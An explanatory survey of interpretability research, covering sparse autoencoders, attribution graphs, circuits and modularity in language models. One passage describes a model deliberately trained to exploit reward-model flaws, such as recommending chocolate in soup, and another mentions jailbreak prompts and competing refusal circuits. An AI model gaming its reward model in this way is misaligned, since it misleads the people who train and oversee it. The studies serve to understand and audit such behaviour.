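
A dictionary that isn't canonical might still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Some requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some harmless examples contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

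An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected SAEs to have an advantage, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful entries should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The best single SAE entry could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

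A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations. The reconstruction error therefore seems to contain information about harmful intent that an explanation based only on the entries would leave out.

Other teams had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding SAE-based detectors to a collection of simpler ones did not consistently improve results. In a separate comparison of steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning worked better than strengthening an SAE entry. Smith and colleagues announced that they would give less priority to basic research on SAEs. They doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not think SAEs were useless.

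Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment didn't really test SAEs. He argued that it also depended on a separate hypothesis, that using few concepts helps a detector generalise to new data, which could be false even if the SAE were a perfect dictionary of human concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a slightly worse result would not have troubled him, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or the SAE had missed it.

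Marks's objection holds for generalisation, but it doesn't explain why a single dictionary entry failed on the training data. If the model represents harmful intent as one feature, a complete dictionary should have an entry for it. The probe can't show whether the model represents it this way, because the probe may have combined many separate concepts into a useful detector.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the failures of SAEs come mostly from tasks in which the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer with it, while the successes come from tasks in which the researcher is looking for an unknown concept. When the concept is known, a probe can learn directly from labelled examples and use all the information in the activations, some of which the SAE discards. But someone who wants to know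 why some news headlines attract more readers can search the SAE's dictionary for entries that predict this, and may find protests, economic inequality or "how to" questions without having thought of them beforehand.

While preparing the data for the DeepMind experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues used SAE entries to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. But they thought they could have found the same flaws without an SAE, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods do about as well at finding misleading patterns and poor data. So discovery is probably the best use of SAEs, but it is still uncertain whether they are better at it than simpler methods.

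By late 2026, SAEs had become a standard tool, and researchers were making more modest claims for them. Barez and colleagues recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximate description of the activations, and using supervised methods when the concept is known in advance. Before relying on an entry, they would check whether removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether it has other effects.

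Some researchers have started to fine-tune a language model together with its SAE, keeping the dictionary's directions close to perpendicular so that each activation has only one description. This may solve the uniqueness problem for the altered model, but the resulting dictionary doesn't show which units the original model used.

### Values on a curve

SAEs rest on the assumption that a model represents things as separate directions, each present to some degree. Two other accounts suggest that some representations have structure that a list of directions doesn't capture.

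One comes from the way a model counts. Many texts have a fixed line width, and a language model continuing one has to predict when the line will break. The model receives tokens, so its input doesn't show how long the line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction. In one example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The word "tin" would fit, because with the space before it the total is 46. "Aluminum" would bring the total to 51, so the model should start a new line.

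The researchers found ten dictionary entries that track the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. This suggested that the model represents the count as a position on a continuous curve, with the entries as markers along it. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 did form a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

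A curve works better than a straight line when the model needs to compare two counts. In a simplified version, a count of n is the point at 2n degrees on a circle, so a line width of 50 is at 100 degrees and a count of 42 is at 84. If an attention head rotates the count by 16 degrees, the two points coincide and the match is as strong as possible. The same rotation works whenever eight characters remain, as with a width of 80 and a count of 72. If the model stored the two counts as plain numbers along a line, multiplying them would give 2,100 in the first case and 5,760 in the second, and the model could not tell from either product that the difference is eight.

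Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's attention heads rotate one curve to line it up with the other at a particular offset. Several heads with different offsets together estimate the remaining space. The extra dimensions let the match fall off more sharply than it would on a circle.

Interventions support this account. Ablating the dimensions that contain the curve had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Within the six dimensions, replacing the average activations for the true count with those for another count changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) uses a similar curve, roughly a helix, as a training target for the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that this could make the model better at breaking lines.

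Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and the features led them to the curve. Their first attempts used only probing and patching and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. This is one of the better arguments for using SAEs for discovery. But describing the calculation with features alone required many small pieces and interactions between them, which the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve removes much of this complexity, though finding it took a lot of work and depended on knowing what quantity to plot. It is much less clear what to plot for a concept such as honesty.

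### Roles and fillers

The other account concerns word order. If a model represented a sentence by adding a direction for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that models avoid this by binding each word, the filler, to its position in the sentence, the role.

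The proposal uses an operation called the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another and arranges the results in a table. Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

| Sentence | Sum of the words | Sum of the bound pairs |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
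| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |

The sums of the words are identical, but the tables differ. A later layer can find the subject by multiplying the table by the subject role, which gives cats (1, 0) for the first sentence and dogs (0, 1) for the second.

To test this, McCoy and colleagues fit a formula of this kind to a network's activations, replace the activations with the formula's output, and check whether the network still behaves the same way. They report close approximations in seven language models, with the most detailed tests on GPT-OSS-20b. They can also edit the structure. When they move "clever" from the subject to the object in the model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaves as if it had read about a clever lawyer.

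An SAE could represent the same sentences with separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 10,000 words and three roles, this would take 30,000 entries, whereas binding needs only 10,003 lists of numbers and a rule for combining them. The formula also worked for combinations missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as subject. That would be surprising if the model stored each pair as an unrelated direction. A dictionary might therefore contain an accurate entry for every pair but not the rule that produces them.

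This method learns the numbers for each role and filler, but researchers decide in advance what the roles and fillers are. That is easy for grammar or arithmetic, where people already have a theory of the structure, but much harder for whatever makes a model deceive its users.

### Found or imposed?

Features depend partly on the model and partly on the SAE used to extract them. The model's activations limit what an SAE can learn. Common dictionary entries return in separate training runs, and strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge entry makes a model talk about the bridge. Neither would happen if the entries were purely a product of the SAE. The character-count entries also appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, and ordinary probes gave evidence of the same curve.

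How activations are divided into features depends heavily on the tool, here a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The size of its dictionary affects whether base64 is one feature or three, and the sparsity penalty favours a single feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that training an SAE yields a sparse description with low reconstruction error, but does not establish that it is the only one. Steering and ablation can show that a feature affects behaviour, but another dictionary could divide the same activations differently and pass the same tests.

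Neurons do not have this problem, and they did roughly as well as SAE features in the experiment on verb agreement. Features have labels that are easier to read, but each label is only as reliable as the evidence for it. A missing entry is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a concept. If an auditor searches a dictionary for deception and finds nothing, the model may still represent deception in a part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, as a combination of other entries, or in a form that no single direction captures.

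## Circuits as a unit of explanation

A list of features, like a list of neurons, shows which parts matter but not how they affect one another. A circuit also includes the connections between parts, which can explain something that no part explains alone.

Suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. Each input is either 0 or 1, and the network has two neurons:

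n₁ = max(0, a + b)

n₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = n₁ − 2n₂

The first neuron counts the inputs that are on, and the second, n₂, is active only when both are. The output is 1 − 0 = 1 with one input on and 2 − 2 = 0 with both on, so the network detects when exactly one input is on, although neither neuron does so alone. If the weight on n₂ were −1 instead of −2, the output would be 1 whenever at least one input was on. The neurons' activations would be the same and their labels would still be accurate, but the network would compute a different function.

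Connections matter in language models for the same reason. Two features can both be active on a prompt but feed entirely different later features, so that only one affects the answer, according to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research. Knowing which later features a feature feeds makes it easier to tell similar-looking features apart, and modestly improves a language model's predictions of which features will have an effect when researchers steer with them.

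### Nodes and edges

The nodes of a circuit are its parts, such as neurons, features, attention heads or whole MLP blocks, each at a particular token position. An edge connects one node to a later one and measures how much the first influences the second.

Researchers can estimate an edge much as they estimate the importance of a neuron, by multiplying an activation by a slope. If s is the activation of the earlier node and t that of the later one, s contributes about s × ∂t/∂s to t. Arora and colleagues then work out how much of the final answer depends on this connection:

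flow from s to t = (s × ∂t/∂s) / t × (credit of t)

Suppose t has an activation of 4 and is credited with 10 points of the answer's score. If s supplies 1 of the 4, the edge from s to t is credited with 2.5 of those points.

The earlier node may also influence t indirectly, through a third node, u. Arora and colleagues got more faithful circuits when they counted only the direct route than when they counted every route, perhaps because the route through u already has its own edges.

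Researchers keep the strongest nodes and edges, then test the resulting circuit by ablation, using measures such as faithfulness and completeness. A benchmark that Arora and colleagues used shows how much ranking edges can improve on ranking nodes. Its circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Each method's score is the distance of its circuits' faithfulness from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. On Llama 3.1, across five tasks, random selection scored 0.74, while an established method scored 0.45 when it ranked nodes and 0.08 when it ranked edges. Some of the gap between nodes and edges is expected, because removing one connection is a finer operation than removing an attention head and everything it does.

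### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. Nobody can tell which from the answer alone.

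The researchers first built a replacement model, in which 30 million learned features take the place of the MLP neurons. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, so each can add to the output of later layers as well as its own. The replacement doesn't match the original exactly, so for each prompt they add error nodes that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws on the others. They then calculate the edges, remove the nodes and edges that contribute little, and group features with related meanings by hand to produce an attribution graph.

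In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that make the model say a capital. The two paths meet at features for saying "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and the memorised shortcut.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. They had already chosen the labels and groups, so they could not adjust these to fit the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

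Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic, because the intervention holds activations in the earlier layers at altered values, which guarantees that features there change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

In their most convincing test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model could have stopped it saying "Austin", but would be very unlikely to make it say "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though they had to activate the replacement features more strongly.

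The swap shows that the model can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but not how much of the original answer came through that route rather than the shortcut.

Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, now has a graph tool that lets users suppress nodes or groups of nodes, so other researchers can try the same kind of experiment on open models. The site demonstrates the tool with the Dallas prompt.

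### The same question in neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the study with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's neurons instead of learned features. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals and traced a circuit for each one. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand.

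For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. The researchers then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 31.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | the word in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | the word in English or several languages; statehood |
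| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un", for one of them |

The groups follow a sensible order, from the words of the question in the early layers to the answer in the last two. To test them, the researchers multiplied the activations in each group by factors between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fit the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer at any strength.

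These are selected results from one question, and the researchers could choose among several strengths for each group. A test of a single neuron on all 50 questions gives a better idea of how general the effect is. The neuron is in layer 23 and is the most important in the "say a capital" group. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value, and this switched the answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions, so the neuron seems to have a fairly consistent role in questions of this type.

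The remaining 234 neurons are a larger problem. Arora and colleagues' method attributed part of the answer to them too, but the six-group explanation leaves them out. The steering tests show that the 23 chosen neurons have roughly the expected effects, but not that they could produce the answer without the others.

### Rivals or translations

The two studies reached very similar diagrams with different units. Arora and colleagues call the match striking, especially as the models also differed. But they already knew the earlier study's categories when they picked 23 of the 257 neurons, so the match is weaker evidence than if they had found the groups without them.

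Two descriptions are translations of each other if their parts correspond and they predict the same results, as with a distance in miles and in kilometres. They are rivals if they predict different results. The two Dallas diagrams mostly count as translations when compared group by group. In both, the model needs a representation of Texas to give the right capital, and interfering with that representation makes the model give the wrong capital.

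The individual parts may not correspond as well. Neither of the "Dallas" neurons seems specific to Dallas, since one responds mainly to Houston and the other to places across Texas. They may represent something like "a place in Texas", in which case Llama has partly moved from city to state by layer 5. If so, suppressing them should also disrupt the same question about Houston, while suppressing a feature specific to Dallas should not. A proper test of translation would have to use both units on the same model.

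In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method works well, and Hu and colleagues want them to test neighbouring levels too. The paper cites evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training, or across model sizes, even when the components that carry it out change.

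This would make "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" a more durable explanation than any particular list of nodes. But someone who wants to monitor or edit a model still needs such a list, and would have to make a new one for each model.

### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku but not how common they are. Even the successful graphs cover only a small part of what the model does on a prompt.

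The error nodes account for some of what is missing. Researchers can measure how much each error node contributes to the answer but can't interpret it. If much of the answer depends on error nodes, the graph mostly records what the features failed to capture. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the original model.

Neither method explains the model's attention patterns. The graphs take these patterns as given, so they can show that a head carried information about Texas to the final word but not why the head attended to the right position. Arora and colleagues also treat the patterns as fixed when they rank neurons and edges. Both methods could therefore miss the same thing, so the similarity between the two Dallas diagrams is no evidence that either includes everything important.

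Reading the graphs also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced reader can often spot the main mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, plus time for experiments. Anthropic estimated that even prompts of tens of words take a few hours, while current models can reason over thousands of words. At two hours each, a thousand short prompts would take about a year of full-time work, and only about 250 of the graphs would be informative at the reported success rate.

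Each graph also applies to a single prompt, and a feature's role can change with the context. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to text about the state's laws and government, which has little to do with finding the capital but could be central to another question. Researchers can look for features and connections that recur across graphs, but they may miss a shared mechanism if the dictionary has split one feature into several.

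Experiments with rhyming poems show why circuit analysis is useful and why its findings are hard to generalise. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before writing the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Suppressing both words and activating a feature for "green" affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. The experiment therefore showed when the model chose its rhyme, which a list of features would not have shown. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. Either the model doesn't always plan ahead, or the dictionary lacked the features they needed.

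### When several circuits fit

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour perfectly without being the only one that does. Suppose the network that detects "exactly one" also has these neurons:

m₁ = max(0, a − b)

m₂ = max(0, b − a)

output = n₁ − 2n₂ + m₁ + m₂

The network answers "yes" if the output is above 0.5. The output is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. If a researcher sets either m₁ and m₂ or n₁ and n₂ to zero, the output with one input on falls to 1, but every answer stays correct. One pair counts the inputs and cancels the count when both are on, while the other detects a without b and b without a.

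As with duplicate copies of a mechanism, a researcher who had found only one pair could tell from a poor completeness score that something was missing. But one set of neurons can still have two interpretations that fit all the familiar inputs equally well and differ on a new one. For example, we could say that n₂ detects when both inputs are on, or that it measures how far their total exceeds 1. These are equivalent for inputs of 0 and 1. But if a were 2 and b were 0, n₂ would be active even though only one input was on, so only the second interpretation would be right.

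Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. When the model names Michael Jordan's sport, one route runs from features for Jordan to "basketball", and another is a general route for naming a sport. In a jailbreak, circuits for complying with the request competed with circuits for refusing it. These routes all contribute to the full model's behaviour, so they don't show that the model has several equally good circuits, but they suggest that researchers who stop at the first convincing route will often miss others.

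The strength of a path in the graph can also be misleading, because intervening on features with only a weak path to an answer can still change it. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended putting chocolate in soup. The graph showed only a weak path to this answer from the model's features for reward-model flaws, and stronger paths from general features for recipes. Yet pushing the flaw features in the negative direction changed the answer to "vegetables".

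Neuroscientists have dealt with similar redundancy by combining interventions. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When the researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

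In a language model, the number of combinations to test soon becomes a problem. Six groups form 15 pairs, but 200 neurons form 19,900, and redundancy may involve more than two parts. Grouping neurons first reduces the number of tests, but researchers could choose the wrong groups.

What an explanation needs to identify depends on its purpose. Any circuit that gives the right answers may be enough to predict behaviour on familiar inputs, but removing a harmful behaviour requires finding every route that can produce it. For scientific explanation, Hu and colleagues suggest looking for whatever stays the same across different conditions and implementations.

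### Units made from weights

Activations change with every prompt, so a graph of them is local to one prompt. Weights stay the same across prompts, so some researchers have looked for units there instead. Since 2025 they have developed parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is for any one input to need only a few of these components.

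A small table of weights shows the idea:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 1 | 1 |
| **Output 2** | 1 | −1 |

We can split this table into its two rows. One component adds the inputs to give output 1, and the other subtracts input 2 from input 1 to give output 2. For inputs of 3 and 3, the outputs are 6 and 0, so removing the subtracting component changes nothing. For inputs of 2 and −2, the outputs are 0 and 4, so removing the adding component changes nothing. Each of these pairs of inputs needs only one component, although it uses all four weights.

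We could also have split the table into its columns, which add up to the same weights, but then both components would be necessary for each pair of inputs. We prefer to use few components, so we choose the rows, much as the sparsity penalty selects one dictionary over another. In both cases, it is unclear whether the units are natural ones for the network or only convenient for the method.

An accurate decomposition of a model's weights would have two advantages over an attribution graph. It would provide a single set of components for all prompts, although different prompts would use different subsets. It could also help explain attention patterns, which attribution graphs leave unexplained, because the weights also determine which tokens attention heads attend to.

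A more drastic approach is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods for building models that are interpretable by design. It forces most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The verb-agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B needed about 100 connections for each of its 1,000 neurons, or about 100,000 in total. With five per neuron, it would have 5,000, which is still a lot but much more manageable.

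A network that can use only a few of its possible connections will generally learn less than an unrestricted one of the same size. The method's developers looked for circuits behind simple tasks that they had designed by hand. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way, but hope to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Researchers could learn a good deal from it about how language models work in general. They would learn less about any particular model already in use, unless they could match that model's circuits to those of the interpretable one, and the developers have only preliminary results on this.

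Models may gain some of the same simplicity without special training. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may let a model store more features while keeping few neurons active, and mention the mixture-of-experts design as another source of sparsity. Developers adopted these designs for other reasons, but the designs could also make circuits easier to find in ordinary models.

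## Modules as a unit of explanation

Even the circuit for a single behaviour can be too large for a person to follow. If a network divided into modules, groups of neurons that worked largely on their own, researchers could study one module at a time and then how the modules affect one another. They can look for structural modules in the weights or functional modules in the model's behaviour, and they may find different groups in each case.

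### Scoring a division of the network

The usual measure of structural modularity is the normalised cut, or n-cut. It treats each neuron as a point and each weight as a link, whose strength is the size of the weight regardless of its sign. For a division of the neurons into groups X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

W(X) is the total strength of the links that leave group X. To get vol(X), we add up the strengths of all the links of every neuron in X, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end. A low score means that little of each group's connection strength goes to other groups.

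For example, six neurons might form two triangles, with links of strength 1 inside each triangle and one link of strength 0.1 between them. If each triangle is a group, the links between the groups add up to 0.1 and each group's volume is 6.1, so the score is 2 × 0.1/6.1, or about 0.03. If one neuron from each triangle switches groups, and neither is on the weak link, the links between the groups add up to 4.1. Each group's volume is still 6.1, so the score rises to 2 × 4.1/6.1, or about 1.34.

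The n-cut divides by volume because, as *GANC* (2011) explains, cutting as little as possible often splits off very small clusters. Suppose a seventh neuron's only link, of strength 0.05, is to one of the triangles. The smallest cut removes that neuron alone. But all of its connection strength would then leave its group, which adds 1 to the n-cut, so the n-cut is still lower for a split between the two triangles.

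Dividing the score by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group. In the example, this share is under 2% for the natural split and 67% after the exchange.

### Clusters in image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) applied this measure to image classifiers, dividing each into 12 groups. Finding the best division would take too long, so they used an algorithm that approximates it. They compared each trained network with 50 copies (100 for the largest networks) in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. They did this because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones is easier to divide, however the weights are arranged.

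Some of their results, with averages where they trained several networks, were:

| Network | n-cut after training | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Small MLP for handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional network for digits | 10.69 | 10.67 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| Inception-V3, for photographs | 2.91 | 2.94 |

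Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and pruning here removed 90% of the weights. The six large photograph classifiers were each easier to divide than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but most of the small convolutional networks were not.

The differences are real but often small. Even in the pruned MLP, about 70% of an average group's connection strength (8.35 divided by 12) connected it to other groups. Inception-V3 and its shuffled copies both look far more modular, so most of Inception-V3's low score comes from the layout its designers chose and very little from what it learned.

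Filan and colleagues also trained MLPs on images of random noise with random labels. The networks were easier to divide into clusters than their shuffled copies when they memorised a set of only 3,000 images, but not when there were too many images to learn. The clusters therefore seem to come from learning. But a network that has memorised noise has no meaningful subtasks to divide between its clusters, so a cluster may have no function that people could describe.

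Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in a follow-up, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the neurons of one cluster in one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. An unusually large number of clusters proved important, but the typical cluster often did not. The typical cluster mattered more than a random group in VGG-16 but slightly less in ResNet-18, another photograph classifier.

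Removing a cluster generally lowered accuracy in many image categories. If a cluster specialised in recognising dogs, removing it should lower accuracy much more for dogs than for other images, but Hod and colleagues found almost no sign of this. In most networks, accuracy fell more evenly across categories than when random groups of neurons were removed. A single artificial image could usually activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random group, so the neurons in a cluster probably respond to related visual patterns. The researchers recommended the method for choosing groups to study more closely, since it does not identify what a group does.

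These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies of much larger language models have started with a particular job and looked for the neurons that do it.

### Neurons for language and for reasoning

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure, called a localizer, to 18 language models. They selected the units whose activity differed most between the two kinds of text. Ablating these units reduced performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units.

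This shows that the selected units matter for language, but not that they matter only for language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises a further doubt. The researchers set the units to zero, and the localizer may only have picked out a few with unusually extreme values. Zeroing those would damage almost anything the model does.

The localizer worked badly for reasoning. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used it on 11 text-only models and five that also accept images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an out-of-date photograph. To find units for mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy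 ones. Ablating the top 1% of units did no more damage to the matching skill than ablating random units. Ablating the mathematics units even damaged reasoning about beliefs more than ablating the units chosen for reasoning about beliefs.

These models may still have specialised neurons. Jamaa and colleagues examined the output of each layer, where single entries are unlikely to have a meaning, as the comparison of circuits built from neurons and from MLP outputs suggested. They also chose units by activity, which may not reflect how much the answer depends on those units.

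In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) changed both choices and got a very different result. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came with a near-copy that had a different answer. In one pair, sunlight falls on either a calm lake or ploughed earth, and the model has to say whether the surface reflects or absorbs it. For each task, they estimated every neuron's effect on the answer, again by multiplying the change in activation by a slope, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest effects.

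They then ablated one task's neurons by giving each one the activation it would have had on the near-copy, and tested the model on another task.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

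The ablations therefore mostly damaged one broad kind of skill. Setting the neurons to zero or to their averages gave similar results, so the objection about extreme values is less worrying here. Vocabulary alone probably does not explain the pattern, because the same analysis of GPT-2, a much weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

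The study by Han and colleagues is the best evidence so far that large language models contain functional modules, but the modules are loose. The average overlap between the neurons for two tasks was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains, so even two tasks from the same domain mostly depend on different neurons. Some of the tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of subtraction written in digits and in words. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and later layers. Han and colleagues measured which neurons tasks share, not how strongly those neurons connect to each other, so their result does not confirm the clusters reported in 2021.

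An ablation pattern like this can also arise without separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 study of small networks in which some damage harmed one skill more than another and other damage did the reverse, although neither skill had its own module. The result may also depend on how researchers rank the neurons. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but in 12 of them, ablating the English neurons did not clearly hurt English more than Chinese. With a different measure of neuron importance, the asymmetry between the languages reversed.

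If the division of labour were like the brain's, damaged models might make the same mistakes as people with aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury. Researchers disagree about whether they do. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which damage to successive layers reproduced the errors that individual patients made when naming pictures. Damage to early layers stopped the model answering, damage to middle layers made it produce words with the wrong meaning, and damage to late layers made it invent words. *Artificial Aphasias* compared a wider range of symptoms and concluded that human patients' symptoms probably reflect how the brain happens to be organised. But a model can have modules that differ from the brain's, so this dispute matters less for interpretability than for neuroscience.

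### Communities of weight tables

A coarser approach treats each weight matrix, such as the one that computes the queries in one layer's attention block, as a single unit. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) call these matrices "modules" and look for communities among them. They use three models from the Llama family, each with about seven billion parameters.

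They gave ChatGPT questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets and asked which cognitive skills each one required. They then pruned a copy of the model for each dataset and recorded how much of every table survived. The link between a skill and a table is

link = Σ (how often the dataset needs the skill × how much the dataset needs the table)

summed over the datasets. Two tables have a strong connection if they have strong links to the same skills. An algorithm for finding communities in networks then sorted the tables into groups.

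Each community had its own mix of skills, but when the researchers grouped the skills in the same way, the groups did not match the standard categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The method could hardly have separated some of these skills, because two skills that always appear in the same datasets in the same proportions automatically get links to the same tables, even if the model handles them in different places. A whole table is also large enough to hold many functions.

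Bhandari and colleagues tested the communities by fine-tuning. When they retrained only the tables linked to a dataset's skills, the weights changed more than in the other conditions, but accuracy was not clearly better than when they retrained the same number of randomly chosen tables. Retraining all the tables worked best. These experiments don't establish whether ablating a community would damage one skill or many.

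### Experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the developers set the boundaries between modules. They replace an MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and train a router to send each token to a few of them. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so they may not have distinct functions even though they are separate parts of the network.

Researchers disagree about how specialised the experts become. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) cites an analysis of OLMoE, an open model, which found that some experts specialise strongly in particular abilities or types of training data. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on exam questions from many subjects and found that a small "standing committee" of experts received most of the routing whatever the subject. These experts seemed to handle syntax and the structure of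 the reasoning, while less-used experts held knowledge of particular subjects.

Both findings could be right. Most tokens in a legal or medical text are ordinary words, so the experts that process them will always receive many tokens. An expert on contract law might receive very few and still be essential to a correct answer.

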